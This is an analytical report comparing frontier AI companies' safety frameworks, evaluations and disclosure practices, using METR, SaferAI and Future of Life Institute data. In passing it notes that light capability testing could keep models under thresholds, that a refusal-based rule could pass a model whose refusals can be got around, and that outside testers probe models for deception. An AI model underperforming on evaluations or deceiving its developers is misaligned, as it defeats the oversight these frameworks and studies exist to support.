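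Another objection is that some non-members barely develop models. Palantir mainly sells data-analysis software, and Scale AI was best known for preparing other companies' training data. Comparing their protection of model weights with OpenAI's makes little sense, and Wang and colleagues themselves consider some of the commitments inappropriate for such companies. The mismatch sometimes raised these companies' scores, though, because those that made no image or audio models automatically earned the points for identifying AI-generated media.

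A fairer comparison uses IBM, Nvidia, Cohere and Inflection, the four non-members that signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. All four had developed their own models. Their scores of 53.3%, 50.0%, 43.3% and 36.7% average 45.8%, almost 29 percentage points below the Forum members. Companies that do little model development therefore account for only a small part of the gap.

The scoring also rewarded Forum membership directly. One indicator gave a point to companies that belonged to a body that shares information about risks, and seven companies earned it, largely because they were in the Forum. This raised members' scores, but the bias is small too. If all four indicators on information sharing are removed, and members are assumed to have earned as many of those points as the published totals allow, members would still average about 73% and the others about 42%, a gap of more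 than 31 points.

The study has no measurements from before the companies joined the Forum. Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months when evidence collection ended, yet they outscored every non-member. They seem unlikely to have built that lead so quickly, so they were probably ahead when they joined. Size may also affect the scores, because a large company has more staff to write reports, answer outside researchers and keep its web pages current. A zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it did not publicise its work, so the scores partly measure communication.

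Companies scored an average of only 17% on security for model weights, and eleven scored zero. All five that earned any points were Forum members, while Meta, the sixth member, earned none. Companies have a good reason to keep some security measures secret, so a zero is weak evidence that a company left its weights unprotected. But Wang and colleagues point out that for each indicator, at least one company had disclosed enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably have revealed more.

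These scores describe companies at the end of 2024, before at least seven of the twelve frameworks existed, and are based mainly on models that have since been replaced. Cohere and Nvidia, for example, published their frameworks after the study had stopped collecting evidence. The scores show that Forum members disclosed more in 2024, but they can't be used to judge who is more careful today.

In a later comparison, the main divide is between the originators and everyone else. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index gave Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08 on a scale roughly like an American grade-point average. Meta, a Forum member with a framework, scored 1.10, slightly below xAI, which has a framework but is outside the Forum, and Zhipu, which has neither a framework nor membership. The index covers only eight companies and reflects the institute's priorities,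 but Meta's score suggests that membership and a published framework are not enough to bring a company close to the originators.

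## How closely later frameworks match the first ones

If the leading developers' practices spread to other firms, later frameworks should resemble the earlier ones in what they require companies to do as well as in their headings. Anthropic's framework lists dangerous capabilities that its models might develop and the protections each would require, while Cohere's deals mainly with risks to the businesses that buy its models.

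### The shared outline

In August 2024 METR identified nine elements in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in March 2025 it looked for the same nine in the later adopters' frameworks. The originators therefore score nine out of nine by design. This makes the list a fair measure of how closely a company followed them, but it can't register anything that a later adopter added. METR repeated the comparison in December 2025, with these results for the nine later adopters:

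| Element | Later adopters that include it | Later adopters that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 9 | – |
| Accountability | 9 | – |
| Updating the framework | 9 | – |
| Security for model weights | 8 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 6 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 6 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
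| Conditions for halting development | 5 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 4 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements, Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four. Together they have 62 of a possible 81, or 77%, so most of the originators' outline spread to these firms.

The three elements that every company included are probably the easiest to accept. Companies usually state in their policies who is responsible and when they will revise the text, and companies that sell a chatbot have their own reasons to stop it from producing harmful answers.

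Elicitation, the least common element, means trying hard to bring out a model's full abilities during a test, for example by giving it tools or training it further on the task. Without that effort, a dangerous model can look harmless. On METR's reading, xAI and Magic have thresholds but no commitment to elicitation, so they could stay below their thresholds by testing lightly. A commitment to halt development could also be expensive, since a company might have to give up a whole product. Companies may leave out these commitments to avoid the expense, but a developer far behind the frontier may also sincerely see little need for them yet.

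Small differences between companies' counts mean little. Between March and December 2025, METR's count rose from three to five for Nvidia and from three to four for Cohere, although neither company had issued a new labelled version. Unless the companies changed their documents without saying so, METR read the same texts more generously the second time.

The frameworks also cover many of the same dangers. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons in some form. Fewer cover automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of more powerful models. All three originators track it, but among later adopters only Magic, Microsoft and Amazon treat it as a separate threat. Meta mentions it only as something that could increase a model's other abilities.

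Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, but not biological weapons. It also excludes nuclear and radiological risks and models that act or replicate autonomously. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research group SaferAI, quotes Cohere's explanation that studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This seems to be a considered disagreement, since a company that only wanted to look responsible could easily have copied the usual list, but it also spares Cohere some of the most difficult tests.

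### One threshold in several versions

Most later adopters have a threshold for biological weapons, and several describe much the same event as the originators do. The table compares five, using passages that METR collected and details from the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

| Company | Who gets the help | What it lets them make | What the help is compared with |
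|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | What was available in 2023 |
| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Microsoft (High) | Someone with medium skill, such as a science education | A known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | Tools and information available now |
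| Amazon | Anyone who is not an expert in the subject | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Other publicly available research and tools |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory experience of biology | A biological weapon | Not stated in the threshold |

In each case, someone with limited training becomes able to make a weapon that normally requires a specialist. Microsoft's High level also covers a model that helps an expert create a new kind of threat, which OpenAI places at its higher Critical level. G42 likewise includes the design of new and more damaging biological weapons.

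The frameworks are much less clear about how much help a model must provide to cross a threshold. Anthropic's threshold depends on the word "significantly", OpenAI's and Microsoft's on "meaningful" and Amazon's on "material". None of these words specifies which test result would meet the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that many frameworks do not explicitly link the abilities they track to the real-world harm those abilities could cause.

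The baseline in the last column of the table can change whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose that anyone can already download a model that guides novices through most of the work of making a pathogen, and that OpenAI and Microsoft each build a new model with the same ability. OpenAI's model could reach its threshold because it is a large step up from the tools of 2021, while Microsoft's might not because it adds little to what is available now. The companies could draw opposite conclusions from identical test results, but METR's table lists both simply as having capability thresholds.

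Anthropic published its fixed 2023 baseline in October 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft adopted the idea of a threshold but not the fixed baseline, choosing instead to compare their models with whatever is currently available. The Frontier Model Forum gives arguments for each approach. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals are less careful. With a moving baseline, many models could each add a little risk without any of them crossing a threshold.

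xAI uses a different kind of rule. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on a test about biology and chemistry. This is easier to check than "meaningful" help, but it measures how often the model refuses. A model that could help design a pathogen would pass if it usually declined to do so, and might still be dangerous to anyone who found a way around the refusals.

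### How much the frameworks commit companies to

METR records whether an element is present, while SaferAI tried to measure how fully each framework deals with it. SaferAI's researchers adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process.

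On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it didn't mention the subject, to 100%, if its treatment was exemplary. Definite promises scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do. One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all the results for consistency. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company could not raise its score by publishing more research or longer system cards.

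| Company | METR's elements (of 9) | SaferAI's overall score | Risk analysis | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | 11% | 23% |
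| Magic | 7 | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 5% | 7% |

The median overall score is 18%. The two studies rank the nine later adopters in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 is identical order. Companies that included more of the originators' headings therefore also tended to write more under them. The later adopters fall further behind the originators on SaferAI's measure. They have 77% of the originators' elements on average, but their average score of 16% is just over half the originators' 29%.

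SaferAI deliberately set a high standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so even Anthropic scored only 34%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Small differences between scores are unreliable because scoring requires judgement. For example, SaferAI scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a rating that covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

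A company can score well even if its rules are poor or it doesn't follow them. SaferAI gave credit for defining a threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model in time. A company with strong internal practices but a short document would score badly.

Some of the scores also describe documents that companies have since replaced. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the latest version in METR's index is 3.4. Meta has replaced the framework that both studies assessed with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*.

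### Microsoft's complete outline

Microsoft's framework contains all nine of METR's elements but scored only 18% in SaferAI's study. It scored 7% for identifying risks, tying with Naver's and Cohere's for the lowest of the twelve frameworks.

Both results can be right, because METR recorded that Microsoft's framework has capability thresholds and safeguards, while SaferAI marked it down for imprecision. The framework grades models from low to critical, but the higher grades depend on undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". It has safeguards for released models, including refusals and monitoring of model outputs, but doesn't specify which ones apply at each grade.

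Microsoft's framework still received the highest score of any company for internal audit, at 50%, and for naming the people responsible for risks, at 75%. It also commits Microsoft to re-evaluating its models at least every six months, in case new tools or further training have made them more capable.

Early adopters' frameworks can be thin too. Google DeepMind helped establish the practice, and its framework has nine elements but a score of 20%. Microsoft's document is about as detailed overall as one of the three that defined the outline. The gap here is within the policy, between its headings and the rules beneath them, whereas Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts a gap between formal policy and daily work.

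### Practices that exist and practices that don't

To estimate how much companies could improve by learning from one another, SaferAI took the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using its normal weights. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The potential gain is largest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long used risk committees, dedicated risk officers and internal audits. AI companies could borrow these arrangements, but few have written them into their frameworks. For example, G42 scored 90% for its management risk committee, while nine of the other eleven companies scored zero on that criterion. SaferAI suggests that the gap may exist because most companies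 haven't adopted mature practices that are already available.

A framework that combined the best practices would score only 39% on risk analysis, and the median score is 17%. No company states its risk tolerance in terms of both severity and probability. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but doesn't say what chance of such harm would be acceptable. SaferAI suggests that the problem could be a lack of innovation, because methods for measuring such risks may not exist yet.

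More imitation could spread risk committees and audits, but it can't supply a method that the firms that wrote the first frameworks lack. If SaferAI is right, a later firm that fully matched the best published practice still couldn't show that its thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level.

The scores do not cleanly separate the two problems. A large company such as Microsoft or Amazon may already have auditors and risk managers but not have described their work in its framework, so its score could improve without any change in conduct. Practices that suit one company may also fail at another, so the 54% is only a rough guide to what is possible, and some companies may not be able to reach it by copying others.

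### Where smaller developers promise more

On some subjects, the strongest commitments come from companies other than the originators. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from outside the five companies that SaferAI considered the leaders in model capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Amazon's account of security is the most detailed, filling nearly three pages and naming particular encryption standards. G42 promises annual external audits of its compliance. Nvidia commits to regular safety drills, and Cohere has the clearest process for deciding which risks to tackle first.

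The number 16 understates what later adopters added, because Meta and xAI belong to the leading five but published their frameworks after Seoul. Meta scored highest for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI published five concrete steps someone might take to create a biological or chemical weapon using AI, which SaferAI considers the best example of such an analysis in any framework.

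SaferAI has two explanations for the 16 criteria. The leading developers may have something to learn from other companies, or companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out. For example, a promise to protect a model that could help build weapons is easier to make if the company doesn't expect to develop such a model soon.

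That second explanation could apply to G42, whose framework has detailed rules for abilities that its models may be far from reaching. SaferAI contributed to the writing of that framework, which may also help explain why it did so well on SaferAI's criteria. The explanation fits Amazon poorly because its large cloud business already depends on encryption and access controls, so its security section seems to describe working systems rather than future plans. These 16 leads therefore probably reflect a mixture of real expertise and promises that were easy to make, and the documents alone are not enough to determine how much of each.

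### Guidance and templates

Companies could get help writing a framework from the Frontier Model Forum and METR. The Forum's *Issue Brief* of November 2024, offered as a starting point for companies writing their own frameworks, recommended five components: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models, reducing risks and governing the process. Its footnotes link each component to particular Seoul commitments. The Forum based the brief on the Seoul pledge, its members' published frameworks and expert advice, and cited the originators' frameworks, Magic's policy and METR's list of common elements.

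The brief recommended covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but said there was no broad consensus about further risks, such as increasingly autonomous systems. Frameworks that appeared three months later match it on both points. Meta and G42 limited theirs to cyberattacks and biological or chemical risks, while Microsoft and Amazon also included automated AI research.

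The brief's summary also calls for a commitment to pause development "or" public deployment, which is looser than the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks remain too high. METR found conditions for halting deployment in Amazon's framework, but none for halting development. The brief might have influenced these choices, but the companies could easily have made them without it.

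The Frontier Model Forum introduced its series of technical reports in April 2025. It said that companies increasingly agreed on the general structure of frameworks but that there was "significant variation" in how they implemented them, and that it wanted to make their approaches more consistent. Its June 2025 report on thresholds gave common names to ideas that its six members described in different terms. By then the Forum listed autonomous behaviour as a third area of emerging consensus, although a member's framework needed to cover only two of the three areas to fit the description. These reports could affect later revisions, but at first they mainly recorded choices that companies had already made.

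METR went further and drafted complete frameworks for companies to adapt. One of them, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for developers whose models are well behind the best, including those that might otherwise argue that the Seoul commitments give them nothing to assess. For each of several inexpensive tests, the company fills in a maximum score well below the results of leading models from early 2024. One suggested test consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. Human experts score 79% on it, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 57.4%.

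A company that adopts this template, such as a small developer, can rely on the inexpensive tests as long as its models stay below every maximum and it hasn't specially trained them on biological or chemical data. It commits in advance that, once a model fails any of these conditions, it will run thorough dangerous-capability evaluations, adopt matching safeguards, and halt development and deployment if the safeguards aren't ready.

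It is hard to tell whether any company has used METR's template. Magic's policy also relies heavily on test scores, but Magic published it in 2024, probably before METR finished the template, which cites a paper from December 2024. METR may therefore have learned from Magic rather than the reverse.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a longer template for frontier developers, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice and secondarily on METR's list of common elements. METR issued an early version in English, French and Chinese. In November 2025, it added a colour key showing which passages came from the European rules, from California's law or from neither. METR warns in the template that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

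In its rule on biological weapons, the template notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each treated a recent model as possibly dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. It then presumes that any model with similar results on biological tests has reached the same level, unless later evidence shows otherwise. A company using the template could therefore rely on the leading developers' decisions without repeating all of their research.

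METR placed this template in the public domain, so a company can copy whole passages without naming the source. This makes the template more useful but its influence harder to trace. Like the Forum's technical reports, the template appeared after all twelve companies had published their first frameworks.

### Copying or responding to the same pledge

The frameworks could have come to resemble each other without any company reading another's. Every signatory to the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds, assess risks, put safeguards in place, establish a process for stopping and assign clear responsibilities. Companies working from the same list would produce frameworks with similar headings.

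However, the pledge alone did not ensure that companies produced the full outline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that IBM responded with a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung with a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. By METR's reading, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia published frameworks without capability thresholds, which the pledge explicitly required. Companies that did produce the full outline may have had help or examples beyond the Seoul text.

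The best evidence of copying comes from details that the pledge doesn't mention, such as elicitation. The only four later adopters to include it were the three Forum members (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) and G42, which had SaferAI's help. If Forum membership made no difference, the chance that all three members would be among the four is about one in 21. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for the Forum's influence, because elicitation is the most striking of nine elements and was chosen after seeing the results. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also have large research staffs who would know about elicitation anyway.

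Distinctive numbers and labels are better evidence that one framework borrowed from another. Naver promises to evaluate its models every three months or when their performance increases sixfold. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, aimed to evaluate its models after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Two companies are unlikely to have chosen both numbers independently.

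Microsoft uses the same low, medium, high and critical levels as OpenAI's first framework. Both companies also rated helping experts with known biological threats as medium. OpenAI later reduced its scale to High and Critical, while Microsoft's document keeps all four levels. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resembles Google's "Critical Capability Levels". These similarities are good evidence that the later adopters had read the originators' work, though companies can use the same label for different standards.

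Similar wording doesn't always show who influenced whom. Magic's threshold for automated AI research refers to a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". METR quotes a nearly identical phrase from Anthropic's policy, but from a version dated May 2025, after Magic had published. Anthropic could have used the phrase earlier, borrowed it from Magic, or taken it from an adviser or paper that both companies knew.

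Ideas may also have spread from later adopters to the companies that wrote the first frameworks. Meta and OpenAI both select risks partly by asking whether the harm would be "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta's framework appeared in February 2025, two months before the second version of OpenAI's. OpenAI may have adopted Meta's test, or both may have taken it from discussions at the Forum. By June, the Forum was recommending frameworks for risks with very similar features.

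Early drafts with dates and comments, or interviews with the people who wrote them, would settle some of these questions. Without those, the most useful test would be to watch whether other companies soon follow when an originator changes a passage that neither the pledge nor any law requires. If they do so voluntarily, the shared Seoul text cannot explain the matching change.

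## Whether testing and disclosure spread too

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the fullest collection of evidence on what AI companies do, as well as what they write in their frameworks. It now covers nine companies. Three are the originators, and Meta and xAI are later adopters. The other four, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), have no published framework.

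### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects employees who report safety problems. They relied mainly on public documents but also used a 35-question survey, which Meta, Z.ai and the three originators answered.

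Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas into an overall score, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and an F is worth 0. Risk assessment is the most relevant area here because it covers the tests that companies have run on their flagship models. The table compares the July 2026 results with those from the institute's July 2025 edition.

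| Company | Overall grade, 2026 | Overall score, 2025 | Overall score, 2026 | Risk assessment, 2025 | Risk assessment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 1.76 | 2.01 | C- | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.06 | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.62 | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | – | 0.87 | – | F |
| xAI | F | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | D- |
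| DeepSeek | F | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | – | 0.33 | – | F |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the index's table but a C+ in its text. OpenAI's score is 2.28, close to the 2.3 assigned to a C+.

### Whether the gap closed

Among the seven companies in both editions, the originators' average score rose from 2.17 to 2.32 over the year, while the average for Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek went from 0.82 to 0.83. The gap between the groups grew slightly, from 1.35 points to 1.49. It should have shrunk if the originators' practices had been spreading quickly.

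That result depends heavily on xAI, which lost 0.58 points while the other three followers gained between 0.10 and 0.26. Without xAI, the followers' average rose from 0.68 to 0.89, a little more than the originators' did, and the gap narrowed from 1.48 to 1.43. With or without xAI, the followers ended the year about as far behind as they started.

xAI's fall also had little to do with testing. Its grade for risk assessment went up, from an F to a D-, while its grades for current harms, governance and information sharing dropped. In risk assessment alone, converting the letters to points gives the originators an average of 2.0 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026, and the four followers 0.25 and 0.5. Both groups improved by a similar amount, and all of the followers' gain came from Meta and xAI, the two that have frameworks.

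Small changes in these scores mean little. The 2025 edition had 33 indicators. Two indicators added since then cover safety incidents and military contracts, which can lower a company's score even if its testing hasn't changed. Only four of the six reviewers from 2025 took part in 2026, along with three others. As with the White House scores, a company that tests carefully but discloses nothing scores badly. This especially affects the Chinese companies, which are governed more by regulators than by voluntary pledges.

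The institute also campaigns for regulation, and its president, Max Tegmark, responded to the 2025 results by calling for "legally binding safety standards". One indicator is whether a company endorsed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute or ignoring it. These are only two of the 37 indicators, and outside reviewers set the grades, although some of them campaign for regulation too. A stricter or more lenient panel might lower or raise every grade, but it would be less likely to erase the 0.69-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta.

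### Six practices, counted

The evidence the institute gave its reviewers is more useful than the grades for measuring diffusion, because it records whether each company followed a particular practice. The table shows how many of the nine companies followed each of six practices.

| Practice | Originators (of 3) | Other companies (of 6) | Which others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations of the flagship model | 3 | 2 | Meta, xAI |
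| Outside testing before release | 3 | 1 | Meta |
| Model card, system card or similar report with the results | 3 | 2 | Meta, xAI |
| Published behaviour specification | 2 | 0 | – |
| Published whistleblowing policy | 2 | 0 | – |
| Report to the G7 Hiroshima process | 3 | 0 | – |

The originators account for 16 of a possible 18 entries, and the other six companies for five of a possible 36. The first and third rows overlap, since outsiders usually learn about a company's tests from its model cards. Meta's first framework had all nine elements METR looked for, but Meta has three of these six practices. xAI had six of the nine elements and has two of the practices. This suggests that writing frameworks spread further than the originators' other practices. It doesn't mean that either company broke a promise, because the Seoul commitments include neither a behaviour specification nor a whistleblowing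 policy.

#### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Testing for dangerous capabilities is the clearest case of a practice spreading. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for risks such as biological attacks. A year later Meta and xAI were also publishing results on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. xAI was less thorough than Meta. It published nothing on automated AI research, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its assessment.

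Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba published no such tests of the models in the index. Z.ai reported its model's score on a public test of finding software vulnerabilities, but presented it as a measure of skill rather than risk.

In several cases the results affected how a company released its model. Anthropic found it hard to be sure whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and concluded that the model needed protections at least as strong as its level 3 protections. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Meta found that Muse Spark, without safeguards, met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and released the model with safeguards it judged sufficient. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its biological threshold, though the model reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks.

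This link between a test and a safeguard separates substantive from nominal adoption, and it was present at Meta, a later adopter. The evidence is weakened because each company judged its own results and safeguards, and because a sample of released models leaves out any that a company held back. In the best-known case of holding back, Anthropic, an originator, judged that Mythos was too dangerous to release without tight restrictions because it had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic put a safeguarded successor on public sale only in June 2026.

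Meta also reported more elicitation, or effort to bring out a model's full abilities, than xAI did. It gave its model software tools, allowed it many attempts at each hacking challenge and tested a version trained not to refuse. xAI also tested a version without safeguards, but its model card doesn't describe using tools or repeated attempts. METR had found a commitment to elicitation in Meta's framework and none in xAI's, so each company's practice matched its framework. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict a weaker match, although two companies are too few to be strong evidence against it.

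Even the companies that originated these practices do not routinely run the most demanding test, a human uplift trial, in which researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. No company ran one on the flagship model that the institute assessed, though Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Frontier Model Forum co-funded and coordinated another, in which Panoplia Laboratories measured how much models including Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices with physical laboratory work. These trials are slow and companies release models every few months, so developers may be relying on older results, which is reasonable only if the newer model is not much more capable.

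#### Outside testing

Four of the nine companies let outsiders test their flagship models before release: the three originators and Meta. The British government's AI Security Institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model deceives its developers, worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The security firm Irregular and the biosecurity group SecureBio each worked with OpenAI and Meta.

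These shared testers could plausibly carry the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described, because a tester who has examined OpenAI's model already knows what a thorough examination involves when they start work for Meta. But the record contains no evidence that Apollo or Irregular persuaded Meta to test more, and Meta may have hired them because it had already decided to do more testing.

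All four companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and none of the other five does. But Meta is the only member that isn't an originator, and one company is too few to tell what effect membership has.

The quality of outside testers' access varies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave at least one outside tester between two and three weeks of continuous access. OpenAI and Meta supplied versions of their models trained not to refuse requests, while Google DeepMind switched off the filters that normally screen its model's answers. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after its staff were already using the model widely. Meta's finished before broad internal use, according to the institute's evidence sheets, so Meta, a later adopter, was more careful about timing than OpenAI, an originator.

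#### Model cards and system cards

Five companies published dangerous-capability results with their flagship models, but in very different amounts of detail. The evidence sheets cite results on three pages of xAI's model card and on more than 50 pages of Meta's report. Page count is a crude measure of detail, but three pages leave little room to explain how a test worked or why its result was reassuring.

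A card is also informative only if it describes the model that people use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the version that went through the final round of tests. Google DeepMind changed its model afterwards and described the changes.

Imitation may have played some part in this spread, but the timing doesn't rule out legal pressure. xAI's card dates from November 2025, before California's law requiring large developers to summarise their risk assessments took effect in January 2026. But the European Union's obligations for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code.

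#### Behaviour specifications

A behaviour specification sets out how a developer wants its model to act, including what it should refuse and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Outsiders can use it to tell whether a troubling answer is a malfunction or what the company intended. Anthropic published a set of principles for its models in May 2023 and replaced it with a much fuller text in January 2026. OpenAI published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times.

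None of the other seven companies has published a specification, not even Google DeepMind. The difficulty of copying one can't be the main obstacle, because OpenAI gave up its copyright in the Model Spec so anyone may reuse it. A company might prefer not to give critics a standard to hold it to. It might also have a specification that it keeps private, since signatories to the EU's code are expected to describe their models' intended behaviour to regulators but don't have to publish it.

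In the second version of its framework, Meta has promised to publish a specification and report how well its models follow it. If it does, Meta will be the first company to adopt the practice after the two that began it.

The related practice of publishing system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, spread for a different reason. Anthropic has published its prompts since August 2024. xAI began in 2025, after two unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions led the chatbot to censor political content and make racially charged statements. Embarrassment over these failures seems to have influenced xAI more than Anthropic's example did.

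#### Whistleblowing policies

Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company follows its framework, so they need to be able to report a breach safely. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index with a published whistleblowing policy. It had released the policy after journalists revealed that it had used agreements to stop former staff from criticising it. The institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to match OpenAI's standard. Of these four, only Anthropic had published a policy by June 2026.

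A count of published policies misses unpublished ones such as Google's. The Future of Life Institute also scored the policies' content out of 10, using survey answers as well as public documents. Google's unpublished rules scored 5.6, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4, and Meta's scored 4.7. The remaining companies scored 1.0 or less. Even the best policies scored nothing for measuring whether the system works, for example by tracking the number and outcomes of staff reports.

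A good policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were inconsistent with their stated rules.

#### Reports to the G7

In February 2025, the G7 group of large democracies launched a voluntary reporting scheme known as the Hiroshima AI Process. Companies answer the same questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment and security, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers in full. All three originators have reported. Meta, xAI and Mistral have not, although they are based in G7 countries. The Chinese companies have not reported either, but their absence means less because China is not in the G7.

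Amazon, which the institute doesn't grade, has also submitted a report to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, so the scheme has reached at least one later adopter. Amazon says it uses outside parties, along with its own staff and automated tools, to attack its frontier models to find faults. The reports are comparable and easy to find, but the companies write them themselves.

### A second measure of disclosure

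Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) measure openness differently. For their Foundation Model Transparency Index, most recently published in December 2025, they check whether a company has disclosed specific facts and score each answer separately. The first question in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, part of that edition, is how the developer obtained its training data. Amazon named licensing, web crawling, machine-generated data and human work, and received the point.

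A reader can check that decision against Amazon's words, which isn't possible with the confidential grades from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. The Stanford method also lets a critic dispute one point without rejecting the whole score.

Its overall score would be a poor measure of whether safety testing has spread, even if every point were correct, because it rewards openness in general. A company can earn points for describing where its training data came from, which is useful to copyright holders and researchers but does not show whether the company tested for biological risks. The answers to individual questions about risk are more relevant.

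### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon is a useful test of conduct because it made a specific promise, has kept it before and recently released a major model. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which it wrote with feedback from METR, covers severe risks unique to frontier models. The framework requires tests before release in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research. If a model crosses a critical threshold in any of them, Amazon must add safeguards or hold the model back.

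Amazon has published such evaluations for at least two models, first Nova Premier and then Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who work on responsible AI for Amazon's Nova models, wrote the second report, which covers the same three areas. Amazon's framework has therefore led to published tests, so Amazon has done more than adopt it in name.

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model for software engineering and other long office tasks. Anyone can download its weights. Amazon's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists Ergo at 598 billion parameters. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with rival models on coding, science and professional work, and ranked it first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests it reported.

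It is still unconfirmed whether Ergo came with the evaluations that the framework promises. The benchmark scores can't confirm this or rule it out, because they measure how well the model does useful work, and a company could publish them without having tested for weapons or cyberattack risks. A separate safety report may also appear after a launch. For example, Krishna and colleagues' report on Nova 2.0 Lite described the model as already generally available.

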